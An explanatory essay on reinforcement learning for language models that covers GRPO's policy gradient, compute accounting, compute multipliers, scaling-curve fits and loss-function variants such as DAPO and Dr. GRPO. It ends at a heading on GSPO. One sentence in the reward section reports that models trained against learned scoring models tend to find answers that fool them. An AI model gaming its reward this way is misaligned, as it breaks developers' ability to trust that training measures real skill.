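# Algorithmic efficiency gains versus compute scaling in reinforcement learning for language models

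## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what it costs

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks. The model tries a problem several times, a program scores each try, and the training software adjusts the model to make the successful tries more likely. Developers apply RL after the model has learned to write from large amounts of text. They use it mostly for mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that RL raised one model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 15.6% to 77.9%.

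A language model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) can improve because its developer used more computation or found a method that gets more learning out of each unit of computation. Usually a new model has both a bigger training run and a revised method, and its published score reflects their combined effect. How much of the improvement comes from better methods, and how much from more compute? Are large gains from better methods still easy to find?

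Whether progress in RL comes from better methods or more compute matters for forecasts because the two have different limits. More compute requires more chips, power and money, which take time to assemble. A better method can be a few changed lines of code, and it lets a developer get more out of every chip it already has. If large gains from better methods remain to be found, RL could progress considerably faster without any new data centres. If researchers have already found the easy gains, progress will mostly depend on how much developers spend on hardware.

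### From a base model to scored attempts

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pre-training, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. Many developers then fine-tune the model on worked examples. The base model here is the model at the start of RL, whether or not it has been fine-tuned.

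In pre-training, a language model gets a right answer at every token, whereas in RL it writes a whole solution, perhaps thousands of tokens long, and gets one score at the end. In the older form of RL for chatbots, that score came from a second model trained to predict human preferences. *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Raschka, 2025) describes how replacing this second model with a plain correctness check made the current wave of reasoning models cheaper to train. For a mathematics problem, DeepSeek's software looked for the final answer in a specified place, such as a box, and compared it with the known one. For a programming problem, it ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek kept learned scoring models out of its reasoning training because, in large runs, the model being trained tends to find answers that fool them.

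The training loop itself is short. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give unusually full details of theirs, for a model with 8 billion parameters:

1. The software draws a batch of 48 problems.
2. The current model writes 16 attempts at each, which makes 768. One complete attempt, reasoning included, is a rollout. Each rollout can use about 12,000 tokens for reasoning and another 2,000 for the written solution.
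3. A checker gives each rollout +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.
4. The software works out an advantage for each rollout, a number for how much better or worse it did than expected.
5. The software changes the parameters to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Then the loop starts again with the updated model.

Their longest run on this model went round the loop 7,400 times, with larger batches.

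### The policy gradient and the group advantage

Step 5 needs a direction in which to move billions of parameters, and the checker offers none. It returns a number, and nobody can differentiate a compiler. The policy gradient gets round this. ("Policy" is the RL word for the model seen as a probability distribution over what it writes next.)

Write p(y) for the probability that the model produces rollout y on a given problem, and r(y) for the reward. The expected reward is the sum of p(y) · r(y) over all possible rollouts. Only p depends on the parameters, so the gradient of the expected reward, written ∇J, is the sum of r(y) · ∇p(y). Calculus gives ∇p = p · ∇log p, and so:

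∇J = sum over y of p(y) · r(y) · ∇log p(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own rollouts, each weighted by its probability, so the software can estimate it by sampling some rollouts and averaging r(y) · ∇log p(y). This calculation doesn't require access to the checker's internal workings.

Since the model writes one token at a time, log p(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in the rollout. The same score pushes every token in the same direction. This is crude because it also reinforces any mistaken step in a solution that happened to end correctly, and such errors cancel out only when averaged over many rollouts.

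Raw rewards are also a noisy training signal. If a problem is so easy that the model nearly always succeeds, one more success provides little information. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward helps reduce this noise. It doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities p always sum to 1 and so the sum of p · ∇log p is zero. Reward minus baseline is the simplest form of the advantage.

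Where should the baseline come from? The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network called a critic to predict it. The critic is typically about as large as the model under training, as Raschka points out, so it is expensive. DeepSeek's alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the critic. It samples a group of rollouts on the same problem and compares each with the rest of its group:

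Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean reward of 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero. Scoring the rollouts +1 and −1, as Khatri and colleagues do, produces the same advantages, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change the result.

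Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If one of 16 rollouts succeeds, it gets an advantage of +3.87, whereas if eight succeed, each gets +1. DeepSeek's full formula also has a clipping rule that limits how far one update can go, and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Researchers have proposed many variants of each of these parts.

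If all four rollouts fail, the mean reward is 0, every deviation from it is 0, and so every advantage is 0 (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The advantages are also 0 if all four succeed. In both cases the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient, although generating it took just as much compute. This is common when a problem is very easy or very hard for the model. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, all the rollouts succeed or all fail in about 32% of groups of four and about 1% of groups of 16. If it solves the problem one time in a hundred, this happens in about 85% of groups of 16. Much of the work on RL efficiency is an attempt to avoid spending compute on such groups.

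### Counting the arithmetic

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so generation takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 for the forward pass and about 4 for the backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) calculates the compute for each RL step as 2 × parameters × tokens sampled plus 6 × parameters × tokens trained on.

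For an 8-billion-parameter model with 768 rollouts of 12,000 tokens, the step involves about 9.2 million tokens:

| Part of the step | FLOP per parameter per token | Total FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generating the rollouts | 2 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Updating the model | 6 | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Running a reference copy, if the method uses one | 2 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |

Without the reference model, the step takes about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, three quarters of it for the update. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does the same calculation and gets 8 FLOP per parameter per token without a reference model and 10 with one.

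The biggest omission from these figures is attention, the part of the network that relates each token to all the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. For a model of this size with a typical shape (32 layers, 4,096 numbers wide), it adds roughly a fifth to the compute at 12,000 tokens, and more for longer rollouts. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) also leaves out communication between chips, the optimizer's bookkeeping and data loading, on the grounds that all the methods it compares share them. That is reasonable when the methods differ only in their loss function, but less so when one of them moves data differently.

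The three-to-one split between updating and generating holds only if the software trains once on every token it generates. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which trains an agent with 8.19 billion parameters, uses the same 2-and-6 rule and finds that generation takes 89% of the FLOP. That is about 24 tokens processed during generation for every token trained on. The method discards groups with identical rewards before the update, and its generation count includes the text the agent reads as well as the text it writes.

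Scoring can also take a lot of compute. A rule-based checker uses almost none, but some developers use a process reward model, a second network that grades the intermediate steps of a solution. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each method. With rule-based rewards, the runs that reached the highest training reward used about 72% of their compute on updates. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the figure fell to about 44%. They attribute the drop to the compute used by the grader, and warn against reading it as a sign that such training needs less updating. Because two runs with equal total FLOP can divide it very differently, they want papers to report the breakdown.

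### Why generation takes most of the time

An RL cluster usually spends most of its time on generation, not on updates as the table above would suggest. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *TAILROLL*, measured generation at 50% to 76% of the time for each step, depending on the workload. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports 64% to 82%, and in *RollPacker* (2025) the training stage takes only 21% to 23%. All three papers propose ways to speed up generation, so the researchers had some reason to pick workloads where it is slow. Still, they got similar results on different hardware and software.

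Generation is slow partly because a model must write tokens one at a time, each with a full pass through the network. During the update, the whole rollout already exists, so the chips can process thousands of its tokens in parallel. *EfficientRollout* (2026) models generation time as the longer of two times, one for arithmetic and one for memory traffic. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes. Writing one token of one rollout means reading all 16 gigabytes from memory to do 16 billion operations, or one operation per byte. A modern accelerator can do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Writing many rollouts at once brings generation to a tolerable speed because each read of the parameters is used for a token in every rollout.

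The batch doesn't stay full, because rollouts vary widely in length. In RollPacker's measurements, three quarters of responses ended within about 1,100 tokens, while the longest ran to 16,000. If the update has to wait for the whole batch, most chips finish early and sit idle while a few generate the longest responses. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation* reports that, in its tests, only one rollout was still running for 46% to 82% of generation time.

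Extra hardware does little about this, because the longest response still sets the time. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that doubling the number of GPUs (the chips that run the model) assigned to generation made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster. Better scheduling does even less on its own, for the same reason. Gholipour and colleagues tested a scheduler that was given every response's length in advance, and its finishing time was within 0.2% of the ordinary scheduler's.

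In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated rollouts and 16 did the updates. By the 2-and-6 rule, the updates required three times as much arithmetic as generation. If both groups were equally busy and every rollout went into training, each updating GPU did about twelve times as much arithmetic as each generating one.

### FLOP, GPU-hours, samples and dollars

All of this makes "efficient" a slippery word in RL research, because a method can win on one measure and lose on another.

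Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that sampling more rollouts per problem did not change the final result of RL. Twice as many rollouts per problem takes about twice the FLOP, so counting only training problems would leave out the extra compute.

One method can also sample more responses than another while using fewer FLOP. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) use a method that makes 30 randomly perturbed copies of a model in each round, scores them, and shifts the parameters towards the copies that did well. If each copy answers each problem once, the method samples 30 responses per problem in a round, compared with eight in their GRPO run. But it has no backward pass, so it uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token, while GRPO with a reference model uses 10. For responses of equal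 length, the compute per problem in a round is therefore proportional to 30 × 2 = 60 for the new method and 8 × 10 = 80 for GRPO, though the two methods may need different numbers of rounds. Latif, Dailey and colleagues note that they have not shown any saving in running time.

"Equal FLOP" can mean equal FLOP spent on updates or equal total FLOP, which includes generating rollouts. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) tests a method that stores old rollouts and trains on them again. The method can be compared with ordinary GRPO on either measure of FLOP, or at equal numbers of training steps. The paper's main comparison matches update FLOP. This is a harder test for the new method than matching total FLOP, because it doesn't count the compute the method saves by generating fewer tokens.

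GPU-hours include costs that FLOP counts miss, especially the time chips sit idle. Khatri and colleagues plot their results against GPU-hours, and one of their clearer efficiency gains comes from a schedule that keeps generators and trainers working at the same time. Much of that gain would disappear if the results were plotted against FLOP, because the schedule reduces waiting without changing the arithmetic per token, but a developer with a fixed cluster would still finish training sooner. GPU-hours are a poor measure for comparing laboratories, though. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run took about 101,000 GPU-hours and the largest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000, but the first trained a 660-billion-parameter model on H800 chips and the second trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the newer and much faster GB200.

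Training costs in dollars depend on the market price of chips, which can change even when neither the algorithms nor the hardware improve. DeepSeek-AI assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour and calculated a cost of $202,000 for R1-Zero, or roughly four cents for each of about 5.3 million rollouts. At twice the rent, the same run would look half as efficient. The company's cost table also covers only the runs and data behind the final models. It excludes the earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, so its total is closer to the cost of repeating the work than to the cost of developing it.

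## How a gain from better methods is separated from a gain from more compute

If a developer changes its loss function, doubles its GPU-hours and gets a higher score, it can separate the two gains by estimating how much compute the old method would have needed to reach that score. If the old method needs 5,000 GPU-hours to solve half of a set of problems and the new one needs 2,000, the new method has a compute multiplier of 2.5 at that score.

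Effective compute is physical compute times this multiplier. With a multiplier of 2.5, 8,000 GPU-hours with the new method are equivalent to 20,000 with the old one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the same definitions in its newsletter but calls the multiplier "compute efficiency gain". Both quantities are relative to a reference method, so a multiplier means little unless its author names that method.

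Effective compute is physical compute times the method's efficiency multiplier, so the logarithms of the two factors add and growth can be divided between them. If a developer moves from 2,000 GPU-hours with the old method to 8,000 with a new one whose multiplier is 2.5, physical compute grows fourfold and effective compute tenfold. On a log scale, the extra GPU-hours account for 60% of the growth (log 4 / log 10) and the method for the other 40%. This split assumes that the multiplier is still 2.5 at the higher score, which is often wrong.

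Two runs at equal compute show how many points the new method adds, but converting those points into a compute multiplier requires knowing how fast the old method's score rises with compute. Epoch AI pictures this as two lines on a graph of capability against the log of compute, with the multiplier as the horizontal distance between them. The multiplier is the same at every scale if the lines are parallel, and grows with compute if the new line is steeper, as seems to have happened with a few important changes in pre-training.

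### What has to stay the same

The multiplier measures the method only if nothing else that affects the score, such as the base model, has changed. Khatri and colleagues used the same recipe on their 8-billion-parameter model and on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. Ignoring the change of base model would wrongly credit the recipe with a multiplier of six. A count of RL compute also leaves out the compute used to pre-train Scout.

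Training data can have a similarly large effect. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice with GRPO, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on those problems plus 5,000 programming ones. After 200 steps, the first model scored 33.1% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the second scored 46.2%. Luck may explain some of the gap, since there was only one run of each, but the algorithm was the same in both. Epoch AI counts better data as part of software progress, which makes sense for forecasting capabilities, but an experiment comparing loss functions has to use the same data for each one.

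The inference budget is the compute a model may use when it answers, mainly through the length and number of its attempts. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on each rollout from about 14,000 tokens to about 32,000, the ceiling of their fitted curve rose from 0.61 to 0.645. Longer answers are a legitimate way to improve results, but they require extra compute on every question, while a better loss function does not.

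The choice of evaluation matters, even between two reasonable tests. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled early while scores on held-out problems of the training type kept rising. The same two recipes could therefore have quite different multipliers on the two kinds of test.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise. An RL recipe has many settings that researchers choose by trial. Khatri and colleagues found that raising the upper clipping threshold in one popular loss function raised the fitted ceiling up to a point and then lowered it. A new method whose inventors tried ten settings therefore has an advantage over an old one left at its published default. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) found that the learning rate was by far the most important setting for its game-playing agents, and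 that the best value could vary substantially with model size and compute budget. So a comparison between two methods can be fair at one scale but unfair at ten times the compute.

### A curve that levels off

To read off horizontal distances, researchers need a curve for each method. Khatri and colleagues propose a formula for the score R after compute C, with the base model and training data fixed:

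R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R0 is the score before RL begins, and A is the ceiling, the score the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. With B = 2, a run has made 20% of its gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. With B = 1, the figures are 33%, 67% and 80%.

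Khatri and colleagues treat B and C_mid as the efficiency parameters, and take a larger B to mean greater efficiency. That is true past the midpoint, but a larger B also makes the curve steeper and therefore lower before the midpoint, as the percentages above show. A recipe with a larger B can therefore look worse in a short test.

Pre-training studies usually fit a power law, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. At low compute this formula falls towards minus infinity, so it can describe only the later part of a run. The saturating curve stays between R0 and A, as a pass rate should. When C is far above C_mid, the two formulas give nearly the same values if D = (A − R0) × C_mid^B.

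The choice of curve still matters in practice, because an RL run produces few data points. Khatri and colleagues had only about 75 evaluations in their longest run. When they fitted a power law to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours instead gave 0.74. The saturating curve gave 0.645 in both cases, close to where the run levelled off.

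### When two recipes have different ceilings

Take two invented recipes that both have R0 = 0.30, B = 2 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours, but have ceilings of 0.60 and 0.52. Solving the formula for C gives the compute that a recipe needs for any score R:

C = C_mid × ((R − R0) / (A − R))^(1/B)

To reach a score of 0.50, the better recipe needs 2,000 × √(0.20 / 0.10) = 2,830 GPU-hours, and the weaker one needs 2,000 × √(0.20 / 0.02) = 6,320 GPU-hours. The multiplier is the ratio of the two, 2.2.

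| Score | Better recipe (GPU-hours) | Weaker recipe (GPU-hours) | Compute multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 1,410 | 1,830 | 1.3 |
| 0.45 | 2,000 | 2,930 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 2,830 | 6,320 | 2.2 |
| 0.51 | 3,060 | 9,170 | 3.0 |
| 0.55 | 4,470 | out of reach | none |

The multipliers in the table are all correct, and they all describe the same improvement. The multiplier rises with the score because the weaker recipe needs more and more compute for its last few points. It would be 9 at a score of 0.519, and no amount of compute gets the weaker recipe above 0.52. A single multiplier therefore can't describe a gain that raises the ceiling. A paper that claims such a gain needs to report both recipes' ceilings and the score at which it measured any multiplier.

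If two recipes have the same ceiling A and the same B, and differ only in C_mid, the multiplier is the ratio of their C_mid values at every score. If B also differs, the multiplier varies with the score, but both recipes can reach any score below the shared ceiling with enough compute.

A method with a higher ceiling can also improve more slowly at first. With the longer rollouts mentioned above, Khatri and colleagues' fitted C_mid rose from about 2,500 GPU-hours to about 11,300. By their formula, at 11,300 hours the run with long rollouts has made half of its gain, while the run with short rollouts has made about 95% of its own. A researcher who stopped the comparison there would probably have rejected longer rollouts.

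### Fitting the curve and testing its forecasts

Before training, Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 randomly chosen problems from a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The model trains on the remaining problems several times, so a rising score on those could partly reflect familiarity. Every 100 steps, the current model attempts each held-out problem 16 times, and they plot the average pass rate. Each plotted point averages 16,000 attempts, so random sampling adds a standard error of at most 0.004.

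The fit leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems. Scores rise almost in a straight line during this period, and with unstable recipes they can stall or fluctuate. The fitting software tries ceilings from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, each with 100 values of C_mid. It finds the best B for every pair and keeps the combination with the smallest squared error.

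The starting point of the fit hardly matters for a long, stable run. Fits to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run gave the same ceiling whether they began at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours. The starting point matters more for weaker recipes. The baseline recipe became unstable at around 3,500 GPU-hours, which leaves roughly a dozen points after the cut-off for estimating three parameters.

To measure how much results vary by chance, Khatri and colleagues trained three times with the same recipe. The fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, so they adopted a margin of error of 0.02 on the ceiling, A. They give no general margin for B, because it can depend on the ceiling. When two recipes have ceilings within 0.02 of each other, they set both ceilings to the average, fit again, and compare the new values of B.

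Three runs of one stable recipe are too few to estimate a margin of error reliably. Even if 0.02 is right, an error of that size makes a multiplier measured near a ceiling much less reliable than one from the middle of the curve. In the invented example, the multiplier at a score of 0.51 is 3.0. If the weaker recipe's ceiling were 0.54 instead of 0.52, the multiplier would be 1.7, and if it were 0.50, the weaker recipe would never reach 0.51. At a score of 0.45, the multiplier would be 1.3 with the higher ceiling and 1.7 with the lower one.

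Khatri and colleagues tested the curve's forecasts by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with the 8-billion-parameter model, then continuing the run to 100,000. The later scores stayed close to the predicted curve. They did the same with Scout, using the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict scores up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

The 100,000-hour forecast was an easier test than it sounds. With the fitted values (A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid of about 10,900), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. The predicted rise was at most about 0.03, even from a starting score of zero, so a forecast of no change would have done nearly as well. The test is still evidence against steady growth, because a straight line through the curve's values at 5,000 and 50,000 hours, with hours on a log scale, would have predicted a rise more than four times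 as large.

### The log-linear law

Several recent studies assume that kind of steady growth, including Meta's work on its Muse Spark model. The log-linear law is

R(C) = R0 + b × log(C / C_ref)

where C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses R0. Each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, b × log 2. This can't go on forever, since the line eventually passes 100%.

Over a limited range of compute, a log-linear law and a saturating curve can be impossible to tell apart. The better recipe in the invented example scores 0.36 at 1,000 GPU-hours, 0.45 at 2,000 and 0.54 at 4,000. It gains 0.09 with each doubling, so a log-linear law fits these three points perfectly. At 8,000 GPU-hours, the log-linear law gives 0.63 and the saturating curve gives 0.58. At 16,000, they give 0.72 and 0.60.

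How much compute a gain in score is equivalent to depends on the scaling law used. If each doubling of compute adds four points and a new method adds four points without changing that slope, the method has a multiplier of 2 anywhere on the line. On a saturating curve, a four-point gain may be equivalent to a small amount of compute in the middle, but near the ceiling it may be more than any increase in compute could produce.

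Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to their two Qwen runs, using scores up to step 200 on five benchmarks (three in mathematics, one in programming and one in planning). Both laws fitted well. They then continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

The run on mathematics problems alone stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The run that also included programming problems levelled off, and the saturating curve better predicted its later scores on the mathematics and planning benchmarks and on the average of all five benchmarks. The log-linear law overestimated those scores by more and more as compute grew. With the same base model and algorithm, a 10% addition to the training data changed which law predicted better.

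It's hard to say why from two runs. Perhaps the mixed run was further along its curve. On MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, its fitted midpoint (C_mid) was about 590 GPU-hours, against 4,170 for the mathematics-only run. But on the 2024 AIME, the two midpoints were nearly the same, at 830 and 810 GPU-hours.

Forecasts for programming and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics. Cheng and colleagues attributed this to noise in RL training, which probably mattered more because the gains were small. In the mathematics-only run, each doubling of compute added about 3.9 percentage points on the 2024 AIME but only 0.9 on the programming benchmark, so a random fluctuation of one point would distort the programming forecast far more. Cheng and colleagues also had a harder task than Khatri and colleagues, who tested their forecasts on problems of the same kind as the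 training data. A model trained only on mathematics improves at programming only if some of what it learns carries over, and there is no particular reason for that improvement to follow a smooth curve.

Cheng and colleagues warn against treating their fitted ceilings as long-run limits, and some of the values are not believable. For the mathematics-only run, the fitted ceiling on MATH500 reached the maximum allowed value, 1.0. For the mixed run, the same scores on the programming benchmark gave a ceiling of 0.485 with compute measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 with compute measured in training steps, a gap about five times the 0.02 margin.

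The runs were too short to estimate these ceilings reliably, because an estimate is mostly guesswork until a run has clearly started to level off. In the mathematics-only MATH500 fit, C_mid was near the end of the data, whereas Khatri and colleagues' 50,000-hour window was more than four times as long as the fitted C_mid.

Theory doesn't settle the choice between the saturating curve and the log-linear law either. Cheng and colleagues derive both from a simplified model with a single training problem, in which RL raises the probability of choosing a valid reasoning strategy. Each law is a good approximation if that probability changes only a little, and the error bound grows with the square of the change. In one of their examples, where the probability rises from 65% to 95%, the error could reach 4.9 percentage points for the saturating curve and 1.75 for the log-linear law. For most of the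 smaller or earlier changes they plot, the saturating curve has the tighter error bound. The derivation helps explain why both laws fit short runs, but it doesn't justify extending either one far beyond the data.

### Intrinsic performance

This problem is worse for researchers who train game-playing agents, because game scores can track skill less evenly than pass rates do. Hilton and colleagues give the example of StarPilot, a shooting game that awards 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for finishing the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. Its score therefore rises unevenly with compute, and there is no reason to expect a simple formula to fit.

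Intrinsic performance measures an agent's performance in units of compute. To calculate it, researchers train a family of models of different sizes in a uniform way and find the least compute with which any model in the family reached each score. That amount is the intrinsic performance of every agent with that score. If the family needs at least 10¹⁵ FLOP to average 10 points, an agent that averages 10 points has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵ FLOP, regardless of how much compute its own training used.

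Intrinsic performance is effective compute with the model family as the reference method. Dividing it by the compute an agent used gives that agent's compute multiplier. Rescaling the game's points doesn't change intrinsic performance as long as the average scores stay in the same order.

With this measure, Hilton and colleagues found a regular pattern in three simple video games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task based on recognising handwritten digits. Intrinsic performance I approximately followed

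I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are positive constants. The first term on the right is large when the model is too small, and the second when it has had too little experience. Making one term tiny achieves little while the other is still large, so a given compute budget has a best model size. By their estimates, that size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.76 in Dota 2 and 0.40 to 0.65 in the video games.

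They consider these exponents uncertain, partly because of tuning. Ideally, each compute budget would have a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule. To save money, they instead took snapshots at different points of the same run, using a schedule that seemed to work reasonably well across budgets.

Intrinsic performance has no value for a score that no model in the reference family can reach, a limit the invented recipes also had. It also can't forecast scores. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) points out that this follows from the definition. Intrinsic performance equals compute along the family's best results, so a run with ten times the compute will have ten times the intrinsic performance, but we can't use this to predict how well it will play.

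Zheng and colleagues instead used a version of Elo, the rating system from chess. They ran every agent on the same set of game levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated ratings from the win rates. The best rating rose almost linearly with the log of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax, a survival game. The average game score was much harder to extrapolate.

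Even so, the forecasts became less accurate further from the fitted range. Lines fitted to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP gave win rates that were off by about 6 percentage points at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, they were about 11 points too high in both games. The largest agents performed as well as the lines predicted for agents with a little less than half as much compute.

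## Changes to the update rule: loss functions, normalisation and numerical precision

Many of the published improvements to RL for language models change the update rule, the formula that turns scored rollouts into a change in the model's parameters. The usual starting point is GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The later rules DAPO, Dr. GRPO, GSPO and CISPO each fix a particular fault in it. Another important change makes the arithmetic more precise without changing the formula.

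### The ratio inside the formula

The policy gradient assumes that the current version of the model generated the rollouts it learns from, but this is often untrue. To keep their chips busy, developers generate one large batch of rollouts, split it into mini-batches and update the model after each. From the second mini-batch onwards, the model learns from text that an earlier version of itself generated, which researchers call off-policy training.

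GRPO corrects for it with an importance ratio for every token:

ρ = (token's probability under the current model) / (its probability under the model that wrote it)

If the current model is twice as likely to write a token as the model that generated it, ρ is 2 and the token counts twice as much in the update. Large ratios make training erratic, so GRPO also uses PPO's clipping rule. This rule drops a token from the update if its advantage is positive and ρ is too high, usually above 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and ρ is too low, usually below 0.8.

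When a developer makes only one update per batch, every ratio ρ equals 1 and GRPO becomes the plain policy gradient, as *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) points out. Clipping then has no effect, so the choice of clipping rule matters only when ratios differ from 1, and it should matter more as rollouts get staler.

### DAPO: more room for unlikely tokens

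A clipping limit of 0.2 is much tighter for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. The unlikely token can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, whereas the limit for the likely one is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Training therefore keeps strengthening what the model already tends to write. In the team's early runs, the rollouts for some problems became nearly identical, a failure known as entropy collapse. Identical rollouts get identical rewards, so the model learns nothing from them.

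DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. The effect compounds over successive batches. If a token's probability rises by the maximum with every batch, it takes about 16 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with about 22 under the old limit. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) compared this change with two alternatives, including a bonus for varied output that switches on when variety falls too low. All three reduced entropy collapse to some degree.

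DAPO's full set of changes raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30% with plain GRPO to 50%. The team added the changes one at a time, and little of the gain came from the loss function. A wider clipping range contributed 2 points, and a new way of averaging the loss over tokens contributed 1. Better handling of responses that ran into the length limit contributed 9, and replacing groups of responses that had identical rewards contributed 8. Adding the changes in a different order might have split the 20 points differently. DeepSeek's own run on the same base model had scored 47%, so most of the gain made up for a weak baseline.

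### Dr. GRPO: two biases in the averaging

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified two normalisation terms in GRPO that they thought should not be there. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both.

GRPO divides each rollout's loss by the number of tokens in the rollout. If a wrong rollout has an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.001 when the rollout has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0001 when it has 10,000. A model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making the answer longer. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones. Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum length.

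The other term is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The usual criticism, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, also makes, is that dividing by it favours problems that are almost decided. That is true of single rollouts but not of a problem as a whole. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the total. If k of G rollouts succeed, GRPO's update for that problem is

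√(k(G − k)) / G × (average gradient of the correct rollouts − average gradient of the wrong ones)

where "gradient" means the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. The factor in front is just the standard deviation of the rewards. With 16 rollouts it is 0.50 if eight succeed and 0.24 if one does, so an evenly split problem has about twice the weight of a nearly hopeless one. Without the division, the factor is squared and the two weights become 0.25 and 0.06. Both rules favour contested problems, and Dr. GRPO favours them more.

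Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate, while GRPO maximises an arcsine transform of it. Under this transform, raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%. A developer who cares about hard problems might prefer that, so it is a bit harsh to call GRPO's normalisation a mistake.

In Liu and colleagues' test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter, which saves compute, but accuracy stayed about the same. Later tests found similarly small effects on accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its experiments with the length correction and got the same trends. Khatri and colleagues found that normalising by the group's standard deviation, normalising by the whole batch's, and not normalising at all performed about equally well.

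### GSPO: one ratio for the whole response

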